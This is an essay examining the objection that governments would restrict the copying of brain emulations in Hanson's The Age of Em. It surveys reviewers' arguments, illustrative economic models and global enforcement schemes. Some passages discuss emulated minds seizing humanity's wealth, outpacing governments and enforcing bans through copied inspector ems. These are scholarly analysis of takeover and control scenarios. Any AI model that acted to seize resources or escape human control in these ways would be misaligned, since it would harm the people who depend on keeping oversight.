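# Would governments stop the copying of brain emulations? An objection to Robin Hanson's The Age of Em

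## The em economy and why it depends on free copying, 1994 to 2016

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) forecasts an economy run by software copies of human brains, made in vast numbers under light regulation. Critics object that governments would restrict, license or forbid the copying, so this economy would form late and slowly, or not at all.

Reviewers and bloggers raised the objection piecemeal, in several versions, and no single text sets it out in full. Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, had begun to answer it in print more than twenty years before the book came out. Any version could undermine much of the book's forecast, because nearly all of it depends on copying.

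### What an em is

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. (In the 1990s Hanson used the older word, "upload.") Building an em doesn't require understanding how a brain produces thought. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares the job to porting a program to a new machine, which someone who knows the programming language can do without knowing how the program works.

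Emulating a brain requires scans fine enough to record its cells and their connections, models of how each kind of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and computers cheap enough to run the result. Any of these three technologies could arrive last. If cheap computers do, Hanson expects a broad transition that people see coming. If the cell models do, he expects a narrow one that takes people by surprise. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he guessed that the cell models would take longest. If so, legislatures would have little time to prepare a law before the first ems went to work.

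### From one worker to a monthly doubling

A computer copies an em by reading out the em's mental state, sending the data to a second machine and starting the copy there. The copy begins with the same memories and skills as the original, so it needs no childhood or schooling. The two then diverge.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the example of a firm with a thousand vacancies for programmers. Today the firm must find a thousand people, but with ems it could find one very good programmer and copy her a thousand times. Its rivals could do the same, so skilled labour would stop being scarce, and programmers' pay would fall towards the subsistence wage for an em, which is close to the cost of the hardware, energy and services needed to run it.

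Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of that cost by the time a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs and a thousand useful "tweaks" (small adjustments to an emulated mind) are available. In the 1994 essay he noted that a family of copies might centralise its decisions about copying to control its price. This would be a private cap on copying, but enough rival families would undercut it.

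An em economy could grow fast because it could add workers as quickly as machines. Low wages alone would not have this effect. Today's economies can add machines much faster than skilled people, and a worker gains less from a second machine than from her first. Extra machines therefore yield less and less, and growth has to wait for better technology. World output doubles about every 15 years. In an em economy, factories that make computers are also making workers, so the supply of both can grow together. Until land or raw materials run short, output can double about as fast as the factories can duplicate their equipment. An em might run a thousand times faster than a human brain, but Hanson thinks this speed should add little to growth.

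One of Hanson's two grounds for a doubling time of about a month comes from manufacturing. In a passage that *Slate Star Codex* reproduces, he estimates that today's machine shops and factories need one to three months to make machines equal in quantity, variety and value to their own. He expects innovation to shorten that, and Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* gives his baseline as a doubling at least every month.

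The other ground is historical. According to figures in IEEE Spectrum, the hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up some 250-fold and then some 60-fold. Hanson wrote that another jump of that size would bring the doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a slower range, about three weeks to three months. A month falls within that range, towards the fast end.

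Two jumps are not much to extrapolate from, and the economist Bryan Caplan complained in Econlib that the book in general mixes excellent points with "overconfident claims". More important here, a ban on copying would affect the two grounds differently. The historical pattern, if it is one, doesn't depend on any particular technology, so something other than ems could continue it. The manufacturing estimate applies to the whole economy only if factories are free to make workers as they make machines.

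### What a cap would do

A small example shows how much hangs on that freedom. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

Suppose output is proportional to the square root of the product of machines and copies, so that four times as many copies, working with the same machines, produce twice as much. Under this rule, half of output goes to wages. Running one copy costs $1 an hour, and at a wage of $1 an hour employers would hire a million copies of a certain worker. Output is then $2 million an hour.

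If the law allows only a thousand copies, the workforce shrinks by a factor of 1,000 and output falls by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000, to roughly $63,000 an hour. Half of this goes to the thousand workers, so each earns about $32 an hour against a running cost of $1. These workers are well off, but the other 999,000 copies are never made.

The effect on growth is more drastic. Suppose that machines don't wear out, that there are no new inventions, and that the uncapped economy doubles every month by putting a fixed share of output into new machines while the number of copies keeps pace. After a year, its output is 4,096 times what it was. Under the cap, the same share of a much smaller output buys far fewer machines, and the number of workers doesn't grow with them. Output grows by about 13% in the first year and by a smaller percentage each year after that.

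A tax, by contrast, slows growth but keeps it exponential. With a tax of $1 an hour on each copy, employers make copies until the last one produces only $2 an hour. The number of copies falls to a quarter of a million and output halves. But the workforce can still expand whenever the stock of machines does, so the economy doubles every two months instead of every month.

| Illustrative case | No restriction | Tax of $1 an hour per copy | Cap of 1,000 copies |
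|---|---|---|---|
| Copies at work | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 1,000 |
| Hourly wage, before tax | $1 | $2 | about $32 |
| Hourly output | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | about $63,000 |
| Output after a year, as a multiple of the start | 4,096 | 64 | about 1.13 |

The exact figures depend on the square-root rule. Hanson puts the share of income that goes directly to wages in rich countries at about two thirds. With that share, the cap would cut output to about 1% of the uncapped level and raise wages only tenfold. The cap's effect also depends on what the law counts. If the law allows a thousand copies of each scanned person, an employer can find and scan a thousand people of similar ability and fill the million posts anyway. Labour stays scarce only if the law limits the total number of copies, or limits scanning as well as copies per person.

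Under the cap, one more copy would produce about $32 an hour and cost $1 to run, so anyone who hid an illegal copy would gain about $31 an hour, compared with $1 for dodging the tax. The restrictions that would do most to stop the em economy are also the most profitable to evade.

### Hanson on bans before the book

Hanson anticipated the political trouble in his 1994 essay, where he considers an emulated contract lawyer who has no particular wish for more people like herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, and she may agree even if the copy has to start out in debt for its own hardware, provided its wages would cover the loan. Most uploads might refuse such offers. But unless someone forcibly stops them, a few who keep accepting can drive the pay of all contract lawyers down to the lowest wage that any one of those lawyers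 will take.

Hanson observes that voters already get upset about genetic modification and competition from foreign workers, and that "machine-people" who undercut their wages would upset them further. He allows that governments might ban uploading, or ban or tightly restrict copying. His answer takes only a few lines. Without a world government or strong agreements among many countries, some country would eventually develop uploads, and a ban elsewhere would only delay the transition. Even under a world government, people might upload and copy in secret, perhaps with the help of cryptography.

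Hanson concedes a delay, which grants the critics a good deal, because one version of their objection is that the em economy would come late. He doesn't estimate how long the delay might last.

Hanson mostly argues instead that a ban would be a mistake. Copying lowers what ordinary people can earn by working, but it raises total wealth, and people who own a share of that wealth can come out ahead. For instance, they might own stock in firms that lend to uploads and profit as the uploads repay their loans. This works only if the law lets lenders enforce such loans and ordinary people diversify well beyond their own wages and houses. Hanson admits that many may fail to diversify and then demand that politicians rescue them.

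If politicians must act, Hanson would have them tax uploads and copies and give the money to those who lose out. Wealth would then grow more slowly than with free copying but faster than with no uploads, as in the example above. He concedes in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would be a tax on the poor that benefits the relatively rich. He also warns that especially heavy taxes on uploads might be unwise, so he presumably has a moderate tax in mind.

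Hanson argues that delaying uploads with a ban would make things worse. Computers would keep getting cheaper during the ban, so the first uploads to escape it could run faster and copy themselves more cheaply, and they might fill most jobs before latecomers arrived. This would increase inequality and make the change more sudden, with a greater risk of military and social instability. Segregating uploads would also be dangerous, because violence is more common between groups that live apart than between groups that trade and mix. Uploads banished to space or the seas would be more likely to become enemies than uploads with human neighbours and business partners.

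These are reasons why governments *should* permit copying, but the objection is about whether they *would*, and Hanson is not optimistic about that in the essay. He writes that political systems have often failed to find deals that leave everyone better off, and "could well fail again". A reader could therefore accept his whole case for uploads and still expect governments to ban copying.

Hanson gave a firmer answer in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. He wrote that laws could conceivably ban robots, or allow only those born with enough wealth for a life of leisure. But without "global and draconian enforcement" the profits would create a sprawling black market, and modest enforcement could sustain only modest restrictions. Huge numbers of cheap robots would probably exist despite the laws, whether as illegals, slaves or free minds behind on the rent. He thought his economic conclusions would hold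 in much the same way for all of them.

That argument works against a weak ban, but it is less clear that a black market could grow into the economy described in *The Age of Em*, where most ems live in a few huge, hot cities with cooling pipes filling about half the volume. Operators can hide a server room from the police, but a city of that kind would need a government that at least tolerated it.

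### Low regulation as a working assumption

*The Age of Em* has a narrower aim than either of the earlier pieces. Hanson supposes that ems are cheap to make and uses standard results from economics, physics and other fields to work out what would follow. Where he needs a further detail, he picks the option that seems most likely, or one simple enough to let the analysis continue. He gives competitive markets with low regulation as an example of such a choice. The assumption is thus partly a convenience, and he can make it without predicting that governments will leave markets alone.

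*Superintelligence 17*, an online reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also makes the forecast for human wages in a world of cheap human substitutes conditional on low regulation.

Hanson's argument also doesn't depend on a particular legal code. In *Rules*, the book's chapter on law, he refers back to a "wide range of legal environments" that might govern copying. Ems might be able to veto their own copying, or they might be slaves. He says the rest of the book depends mainly on ems usually being created whenever a job would produce a few times the cost of the hardware. He grants that strong global coordination could prevent this, though it would need surveillance that is hard to manage.

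That condition still holds under the tax in the example, since employers make a copy for any job worth twice the running cost, but it fails badly under the cap, which leaves jobs worth ten or twenty times the running cost unfilled. Governments will almost certainly regulate ems, but the critics' objection works only if governments hold the number of copies far below what employers would pay for, and keep it there while the reward for cheating grows. Near the end of the book, Hanson lists laws restricting em copying among the variations on his main scenario, but he discusses those variations only briefly.

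Hanson's own estimates are consistent with his critics being right. Slate Star Codex reports that he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations given his key assumptions, and at least 10% if they are not assumed. If the analysis is useful only where the assumptions hold, these figures imply about a one-in-three chance that they do, though both are lower bounds and the inference is rough. One of the assumptions is that ems arrive while other artificial intelligence is still less than halfway to human ability. Hanson has bet Matthew Barnett that ems will come before human-level AI built from scratch, and forecasters on the site Metaculus put his chance of winning at 3% (*Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*).

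It is harder to tell whether low regulation is one of the key assumptions. The chapter titled "Assumptions" deals with brains, emulations and the pace of AI, while low regulation comes up a chapter earlier, in the discussion of method. If low regulation is not a key assumption, then a world that has ems but strictly limits their copying meets the conditions of the 30% estimate, and it may be one of the many cases in which Hanson does not expect his analysis to be useful.

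## The objection in the reviews of 2016, and Hanson's answers

In a passage of the book that Bryan Caplan reproduces in Econlib, Hanson explicitly assumes that society will mostly be unable to stop changes that many people would regret, including the dominance of robots and the loss of ordinary people's power to earn a wage. He also expects resistance. In another passage, which Slate Star Codex quotes, he tells readers who may want to fight to prevent the em future that their values may indeed require this, but that they should first try to see the em world as its typical residents would. He doesn't say in that passage who would win.

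The reviewers of 2016 who thought politics would obstruct the em economy had different outcomes in mind. Rules might delay it, slow it down or prevent it, with very different effects on output. Without restrictions, an economy that doubles every month grows to about 17 million times its starting size in two years. If a law delays the start by one year and then lapses, the economy is 4,096 times its starting size after the two years and reaches 17 million times a year later. If rules stretch the doubling time from a month to a year, output only quadruples in two years, and the shortfall grows for as long as the rules last. If no em economy forms, the world economy keeps doubling every 15 years and grows by about 10% in two years.

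### Caplan on zoning

Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, argued in early June 2016 that growth would be slow. He granted the technology but disputed that the economy would double every month. He wrote that the real world has "literally hundreds of bottlenecks" to such growth, and that something as simple as zoning could hold it back. He expected Hanson to answer that ems would start in whichever country had the friendliest rules, but he said even the friendliest countries have plenty of regulatory hurdles, especially for technologies that threaten those in power. He also named limits unrelated to politics, such as natural resources and any crucial task that ems do badly, which humans would have to do at their usual pace.

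Caplan said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Doubling that rate would cut the time the economy takes to double from 15 years to about seven and a half. Hanson predicts that it will double in a month, which is 1/180 of the time it takes today.

Zoning governs buildings, but it could limit copying indirectly, because copies run on computers and computers need buildings to house them. Caplan doesn't work through how so mild a rule could have so large an effect, though an invented example makes it plausible. Suppose a planning office takes six months to approve a site. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, developers who want to keep up with growth must apply for new space equal to about 2% of what already exists. If the economy doubles every month, they must apply for 63 times what already exists, on behalf of firms that haven't been founded yet, and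 the office must process all the applications. Growth will be delayed if developers are unwilling to take that risk or the office falls behind.

Elias Hakansson, a reader who commented on Caplan's summary of his views in Econlib, answered this well by pointing out that politics and organisation among ems would also run a thousand times faster. If ems at that speed staffed the planning office, a six-month review would take them less than four and a half hours. But human governments would first have to hand the office over to them, and Caplan doubts that those in power would help a technology that threatens them.

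If Caplan is right about zoning, that weakens Hanson's prediction that the economy will double every month far more than his prediction of subsistence wages. When sites are scarce but copying is unrestricted, ems still compete with one another for jobs. Rents on server space rise and the owners of approved sites collect the gain, while ems still earn about what it costs to run them.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agreed that today's economy tolerates many delays that would have to be cut for it to grow much faster, and that regulation would delay the start of the em economy. But his book, he wrote, is mainly about what happens after people have overcome such obstacles. He argued that Caplan's reasoning could also have been used to rule out the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, which happened even though obstacles probably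 delayed them. He asked whether Caplan really thought nobody would ever overcome the obstacles to ems, given that the first city or nation to do so might soon dominate all the others.

So Hanson concedes delay, as he had in 1994, but he does not concede that rules would keep slowing the em economy once it had begun. He treats regulation as an obstacle that a society overcomes before fast growth starts. Caplan disputed this in Econlib in mid-June 2016, writing that monthly doubling requires overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks" because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. In the planning example, clearing one backlog helps for about a month, and then the office faces twice as many applications.

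Caplan has the stronger argument about whether regulation would slow growth. The industrial economy has kept doubling despite many rules, which supports Hanson, but a doubling time of 15 years gives legislatures and planning offices plenty of time to adjust. Hanson's scenario requires governments to keep clearing obstacles month after month. A government might do so for the chance to dominate the world, if a single permissive place could outgrow the rest.

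Caplan's odds are much harder to defend. He gave ems a 1% chance of emerging within a century. If they did, he thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that they would make the world economy double every month. In his earlier summary he had gone further, writing that the economy will never double even in a year, whatever happens with AI, because of political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, asked in the comments which part of the infrastructure no amount of technological progress could double in a year. Caplan's hurdles are a reason to expect slower growth than Hanson does, but he doesn't name one that could never be removed, as his earlier claim requires.

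Hanson's confidence that somebody will clear the obstacles rests on a broader belief that societies tend to move towards efficient arrangements. The political scientist Henry Farrell questioned this belief in *The Age of Em Won't Happen*, posted on the blog Crooked Timber on 19 June 2016. Farrell sees only limited convergence in actual markets, and he attributes it at least as much to politics and people's preference for others like themselves as to the discovery of what works best. He agrees with the economist Tyler Cowen that the age of em won't happen, but he doesn't propose or predict a ban. His argument gives more support to the view that nobody can tell what will happen.

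In *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, Hanson compared his forecast to predicting climate rather than weather. He asked whether Farrell really thought that moves away from efficiency were as likely as moves towards it. Farrell probably doesn't, but a weak tendency towards efficiency might take a century to end a ban, and Hanson gives no reason in his reply to expect the ban to end sooner.

### Kingsland on taboo

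Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer, had already suggested a softer restraint when he challenged Hanson's forecast of low wages. Hanson quotes him in *Age of Em Criticism*: "Perhaps it would become taboo to replicate yourself, akin to teenage pregnancy?" If nearly all ems refused to make copies, skilled workers would stay scarce and well paid. Kingsland only raises the possibility, but such a taboo, if it held, would prevent the economy that Hanson describes.

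Hanson answered in one sentence, which also addressed another reviewer's hopes for high wages. He wrote that for most of preindustrial history, marginal productivity (the output that one more worker adds) was typically very low despite taboos against having children.

This is a good answer to the idea that a taboo would stop copying, and the ease of copying makes it stronger. One em who ignores the taboo can fill a million jobs, while a couple who ignored a taboo on large families might raise ten children. Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex makes the general point in his review, although he is worried there about employers altering their ems' minds. He writes that, on Hanson's assumptions, an em world could ignore the moral horror of 99% of the population by copying the 1% who are willing.

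Suppose 1% of ems agree to copying and the other 99% always refuse. If the willing group doubles every month, it outnumbers everyone else within seven months. Employers would still need enough talent among the willing. But if a thousand scanned humans are enough to staff the economy, as Hanson thinks, 1% of a pool of a hundred thousand suitable people would supply them.

In July 2016 Caplan argued in Econlib that humans will at first control which brains they copy, and that without "moral or legal barriers" self-interest will guide their choices. Employers could then select workers for docility, so a taboo among ems would hardly matter, though one among the humans who own the computers might.

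None of this addresses a law that a state enforces. A taboo mostly works on people who share it or care what others think. A state can also punish the employer, the lender and the owner of the hardware, whatever they think of copying, and it can raise the penalty to outweigh the gain. In the earlier example with a cap of a thousand copies, an illegal copy brought in about $31 an hour, or $93,000 over a year of 3,000 working hours. If inspectors found one hidden copy in ten each year, a fine above $930,000 would make hiding copies unprofitable.

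Inspectors might not be able to find one in ten, but that depends on how well operators can hide computers, which we can't judge from birth rates before the industrial era. A closer parallel would be a state that limited births by law and enforced the limit, and Hanson gives no such example in his reply.

In a market, Alexander's willing 1% is enough to get something done, but in a legislature the horrified 99% can forbid it. If every copy had a vote, they would have to act early, because the willing ems in the example above would have a majority within seven months. But in a line that Alexander quotes from the book, Hanson calls a clan of copies "a natural candidate unit" for political representation, among other purposes. If each clan had one vote instead, willing ems could multiply without gaining any votes, and a ban could last.

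### Baum on whether to make ems at all

Later in 2016, Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote a guest post for Scientific American's blog network titled *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* According to a summary by his colleague Robert de Neufville, Baum thinks uploading could bring substantial benefits but would also create new risks. One is that ems might not be conscious, in which case a world that replaced humans with them would lose what makes life worth living. Another is that a few big bombs could destroy a population packed into a few megacities. Baum also thinks Hanson is too hopeful about humans living off their investments, since clever ems should find a way to take the income for themselves.

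Despite its title, the post proposes no limit on copying. Baum considers delaying research that uploading would need, in fields such as neuroscience and imaging, until people better understand whether uploading is a good idea. He hesitates even over that, because the same research is also useful for medicine, pollution monitoring and landmine detection. He thinks the benefits probably outweigh the risks in the near term, and says only that some lines of research may eventually need to be restricted.

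In his later review, *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (2017), Baum criticizes Hanson's advice more sharply. He complains that Hanson barely considers whether creating ems would be good, yet proposes subsidies to speed their arrival. Baum calls this position "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous".

Baum is arguing about what people should do, and he doesn't predict that governments will hold back the research. Doing so would delay ems, or prevent them if governments never relented. A restriction on research has one advantage over a cap on copies, because nobody can earn $31 an hour by running an illegal em until somebody has a working one. But Hanson warned in 1994 that a delay would make the eventual change more abrupt.

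The reviewers also disagreed about how humans would fare, which affects whether voters would want a ban. Caplan thinks the scenario Hanson describes is very good for humans, who would own most of the wealth and remain "ultimately in charge". People in that position could restrict copying but would lose money by doing so. Bill Woolsey, a reader commenting on Caplan's rejoinder, asked why humans in charge would let resources be used simply to increase the number of ems. On Hanson's account, the number would grow even if nobody wanted it to, because each owner gains by making one more copy. Only a rule binding on all owners would stop them.

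Hanson didn't answer Woolsey's question or comment under the rejoinder. On 9 June he had replied to four readers under Caplan's first critique, but he didn't mention bans. He came closest to the subject when he told a reader who expected humans to control the ems that controlling "isn't always so easy", and pointed to how much control shareholders have over public firms.

The people most likely to demand a ban are those who own nothing. Baum quotes Hanson's book as saying that humans with no stake in the em economy are "likely to starve". Owners would have reason to worry too, if Caplan is right about the danger of expropriation. He estimates that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's wealth, the risk over one human year would be around 40%, because about a hundred em generations would pass in that time. Caplan doesn't predict a ban on this basis, but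 this risk is a better reason to expect one than anything he says about zoning.

### How a delay could become prevention

Hanson's concession to Caplan may weaken his case more than he acknowledges. PMP, a commenter on Farrell's post, argued that even with a working emulation, science and society would lean towards large numbers of narrow, single-purpose AI tools, partly because people would not quietly overlook an enslaved underclass of human-level minds. If such tools can do most jobs, a country loses little by banning the copying of ems, and its government has little reason to lift the ban.

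Hanson's scenario also has a deadline, since ems must arrive before other AI is halfway to human ability. A ban that lasted past that point would in effect prevent his em economy, even if the law later lapsed. How much conceding a delay weakens his case therefore depends on how long the delay lasts, and he gave Caplan no estimate.

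## Whether one permissive jurisdiction would be enough, 2016 to 2018

How long a delay lasts depends partly on whether a single country could end it, and Hanson thinks one could. He made the case most clearly while still writing the book, in an interview with the journalist George Dvorsky for io9, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* He assumes low regulation both for convenience and because places whose rules put them at a disadvantage would lose ground in a competitive em economy. If most human-run governments are slow and cautious about the first ems, he expects the em economy to flourish in the few places that move quickly, and "such places would soon dominate the world".

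Hanson doesn't expect those places to be lawless. He told Dvorsky that many jurisdictions would eventually regulate many things, and that the most likely rules are ones that help a place compete, such as intellectual property rules that encourage innovation. A minimum wage for ems would make a place less competitive. Firms would evade it with hidden copies, and a government might need draconian measures to enforce it. Such a law would, in effect, restrict copying. In the earlier example, a minimum wage of $2 an hour leaves a quarter of a million copies at work, the same number as the $1 tax.

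Carl Shulman had already described how one country's lead might affect others in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), a paper for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He argued that if economies can double in weeks, one nation could quickly gain economic and military superiority over nations that forbid its methods. Those nations might drop their rules to avoid this. If they didn't, the leading nation might disarm them or impose its values by force.

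The defection reply, as it might be called, has four premises:

1. Some city or country permits em copying while others restrict it.
2. That place can get the hardware and the brain scans it needs.
3. Its economy then grows much faster than everyone else's.
4. The other governments neither stop it in time nor hold to their own bans.

The reply needs only one country to permit copying, and with nearly 200 countries in the world, it is easy to grant that one would. If that country outgrew all the others a hundredfold, it would create the economy Hanson describes even if copying stayed illegal everywhere else. But it would have to survive long enough to do so, which depends above all on how fast it grows.

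### How long a defector would need

Suppose the defector starts with 0.1% of world output, slightly more than Luxembourg's share today, while the rest of the world keeps doubling its output every 15 years. The rest then starts 999 times as large, so the defector must double its output relative to the rest almost ten times to catch up. If the rest barely grows during that time, this takes about ten doublings of the defector's own output, but a defector growing at only twice the rest's rate needs about twenty. If the defector's output doubles every *d* years, it catches up after log₂(999) ÷ (1/*d* − 1/15) years.

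| Defector's output doubles every | Time to match the rest, starting from 0.1% of world output | Time to match the rest, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Month | about 10 months | about 7 months |
| Year | about 11 years | about 7 years |
| 7.5 years (twice today's growth rate) | about 150 years | about 100 years |

The last column roughly measures how much warning other governments would get, since they could hardly overlook an em economy that produced 1% of the world's output. The starting size matters much less than the growth rate. A defector that started a tenth as large and doubled monthly would reach 1% only about three months later.

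Hanson's forecast is the top row. Caplan wrote in Econlib (2016) that he would be amazed if an em economy doubled the world's growth rate, so the bottom row is the most he finds credible. In his short summary in Econlib (2016), he denies that the world economy will ever double in a year, which counts against the middle row as well.

Both of Caplan's limits concern the world economy, so a small place could grow quickly for some time without breaking them. A defector whose economy doubled every year would take nearly seven years to double the world's growth rate, and by then it would produce about 7% of the world's output. But Caplan's reason for the limits, that faster growth runs into more bottlenecks, applies to single countries too.

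Hanson answered Caplan that people would overcome the obstacles because a city or nation that did so might soon dominate the world. This defection reply can't settle their argument about growth, because it assumes that very fast growth is possible, which is what they dispute. A government that could expect to catch up in 150 years would have little reason to defy all the others. Caplan predicted in Econlib that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him, but he cited no survey.

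In his outline of the book, Hanson suggests that the em era might last only a year or two before something else replaces it. Even at the speed he assumes, a single permissive jurisdiction would spend ten months of that time overtaking the ordinary economies around it.

### What other states could cut off

Other states could respond with sanctions, trade bans or force, but they would struggle to keep brain scans from a country that allowed copying. A scan is data, and the country would need to obtain each one only once. Hanson told io9 that some ems would offer themselves as "open source", free for anyone to copy and put to work, so the country might not have to steal its first scans.

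Hardware is a better target because the defector needs more of it at every doubling. To match the rest of the world, it would need roughly a thousand times the equipment it started with. A small country makes few of these machines itself, and probably none of the most advanced chips.

An embargo could therefore slow growth as well as hinder the start. One of Hanson's arguments for fast growth, in a passage that Caplan reproduces in Econlib, begins with 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long to make, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. If an embargo made the other half take a hundred times as long, reproduction would take about ten months, and a defector whose whole economy doubled at that pace would need nearly nine years to match the rest of the world. The defector would probably learn to make the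 missing parts well before then, so an embargo seems more likely to delay it than to stop it permanently.

An embargo also needs fewer participants than a worldwide ban. The countries that make the scarce parts have to agree, and other countries matter only if they resell those parts.

How easily one permissive jurisdiction could undermine a ban on copying depends on which of the three technologies behind ems arrives last. If scanning arrives last, the scanners will be new and rare, and governments will have had warning. If models of brain cells arrive last, as Hanson guessed in 2008, fast computers and good scanners may already be widespread, which would make it easier for a jurisdiction to defect.

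### Holding a ban everywhere

Hanson concedes in the book that strong global coordination could prevent mass copying, but only with surveillance that is hard to manage. His chapter outline lists variations on the main scenario, including stronger global governance and, separately, laws restricting em copying. He adds that the first cities to support ems gain an advantage. Critics who think the em economy would never form need both variations at once, because without strong global governance, a jurisdiction could still permit copying when others restrict it.

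The blogger Peter McCluskey examined the prospects for such coordination in July 2017 on his site, Bayesian Investor. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that competition might fill the distant future with agents who lack something people value, such as consciousness or fun. Preventing that would take rules that hold everywhere, so McCluskey looked at how well the world has managed such rules so far.

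His main hopeful example is CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer, which governments agreed in 1987 to limit. He calls the results inconclusive for carbon emissions, nuclear proliferation and steroid use by athletes. He concludes that success seems to require wide agreement on what result is valuable and how to measure it. Detection and enforcement must also take few resources compared with the benefits of defecting.

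An agreement to stop em copying looks much less promising than the one on CFCs. A manufacturer who gave up CFCs could switch to other chemicals, but an employer has no substitute for ems unless other AI can do the same work. Agreement on CFCs was also slow by the standards of the table above, coming 13 years after chemists published their warning about the ozone layer in 1974. If governments took as long over ems, and began only when the defector did, a defector that doubled every year would draw level with the rest of the world two years before they signed.

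McCluskey writes that finding small violations would be "unpleasantly hard". Some authority would need the power to inspect almost any software, and enough understanding of it that the owner couldn't mislead the inspectors. He thinks that a world with such an authority could probably sustain itself, but that getting there would be fairly costly.

Perhaps the authority doesn't need to catch every violator. Most laws reduce crime to a tolerable level, and McCluskey notes that punishing drunk drivers works better than outlawing alcohol. He considers letting some region, perhaps a whole planet, run any software while inspectors check only the information that leaves it, though the record of computer security gives little hope of an absolute guarantee. Or governments could wait to suppress violators until the violators controlled 1% or 2% of the universe.

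He thinks waiting could work against altered versions of existing ems, because their advantage would probably be small and the fastest ems would have plenty of time to react. Waiting would not work if uploading itself destroyed what people value. Ems multiply so much faster than humans that he doesn't expect anyone to stop them once they reached 1% of the human population, so in that case the world would need draconian enforcement fairly soon. The table supports him if growth is fast. A defector that doubles monthly goes from 1% of world output to parity in about seven months, which is little time to assemble a coalition.

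McCluskey is more hopeful about controlling the start of the age of em. Uploading will probably need specialised hardware that is hard to build at first and therefore somewhat easy to regulate. Worldwide limits on scanners, or perhaps on big server farms, could postpone the age of em. He expects that ordinary people will eventually be able to make such equipment with their own 3D printers, and that scanners built for medicine may also make uploading possible. But home-made equipment would help smugglers more than states, and smugglers alone could hardly build an em city.

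McCluskey also doubts that popular anger would produce effective law. He can easily imagine voters asking most governments to outlaw uploading, but he is sceptical that they would "distinguish well-enforced laws from symbolic laws". This weakens the critics' case considerably, because a politician could satisfy voters with a ban that did little, and a country could defect simply by not enforcing its ban. McCluskey thinks most people may want only a short postponement, until more advanced AI offers a better way to coordinate, and he isn't sure that enough governments would agree even to that. He knows of no good reason to support such limits, since he expects the first uploads to keep whatever people value.

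If governments failed to prevent the first uploads, they might still try to destroy em cities after the em economy took off. McCluskey is "quite uncertain" whether they could. Ems would have different weak points from humans, which gives humans some hope of winning. But ems would soon think much faster than humans, and he doesn't know how well they could flee or hide.

Em cities would be hard to hide. On Hanson's account, ems running at a thousand times human speed need to be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality, so most ems crowd into a few big city-states. The defector would also be small at first. Five months after its output began doubling every month, it would produce only about 3% of the world's total. But one of these fast ems would experience those five months as more than 400 years, which it could use to prepare.

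Threats might not work well either. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but certain to lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. That would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but a society of copies willing to die for one another could treat it as routine, because new hardware would soon replace the losses.

### Copies as inspectors

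Ems' willingness to sacrifice themselves for shared aims could also make a worldwide ban easier to enforce. Shulman calls a group of related ems with this willingness a "superorganism". A government could test one em exhaustively for loyalty, save its mental state, and staff a police force with copies of it. A fresh copy of the saved state would replace each officer after a short period of work, before the officer's loyalties had time to drift. There could be one officer for every other resident. Shulman says these police could enforce rules on em reproduction, among other things, and warns that they could also uphold a permanent totalitarian state.

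Treaties between countries that distrust each other usually fail if neither side can inspect the other. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams made up of copies of each government's own trusted em. The inspectors would run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and all of them could examine the same sensory feeds. Each could independently alert the world to a violation. Their messages would be public, and short to prevent them from containing hidden codes. Governments could also regularly reset the inspectors to their saved states, so that a country could admit them without fearing that they would take its military secrets home. Shulman thinks that with enough such teams, several superorganisms could merge into a single global authority.

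In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that shared values have never worked well on a large scale. Firms and teams enforce more loyalty than nations do, and even people with identical values can coordinate badly. He also argued that short-lived copies of a single em would innovate less, because there may be no easy way to merge what different copies learn into one mind. Evolution has already adapted human minds to loyal teams, so adapting them further might reduce their mental agility somewhat. Property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains from coordination more efficiently. He concluded that organisations of ems might at most be somewhat larger than today's, and far too small to encompass a civilisation.

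These are good reasons to doubt that superorganisms would take over the economy, but they are weaker objections to the plan for inspectors, which Hanson doesn't discuss in the post. He agrees that loyalty works best in small groups, and an inspection team is small and doesn't need to innovate much. Contracts and property rights are also little help between governments when no court has authority over them.

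Hanson's own book describes similar methods. In it, police "spurs", copies that last only for a short task, study private information and report only the violations they find. McCluskey refers readers to the book's section on surveillance for reasons why detecting violations might be feasible.

A government that wants to stop ems altogether can't use these inspectors until ems exist. It would then have to run a great many of them itself, perhaps as many as it has citizens, and persuade the defector to let them in. A limit on copying could allow that exception for the police, but a complete ban could not. If the defector doubled every month, governments would have less than a year to build the force and agree on its powers.

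## Hanson's wider views on regulation and global limits, 2014 to 2026

Two years before the reviews appeared, Hanson predicted in *Regulating Infinity*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that many people would want limits on future minds. The magazine *Global Government Venturing* printed a version in September 2014. Hanson was writing about futurists he had noticed who wanted to stop later generations from drifting away from the values of earlier ones.

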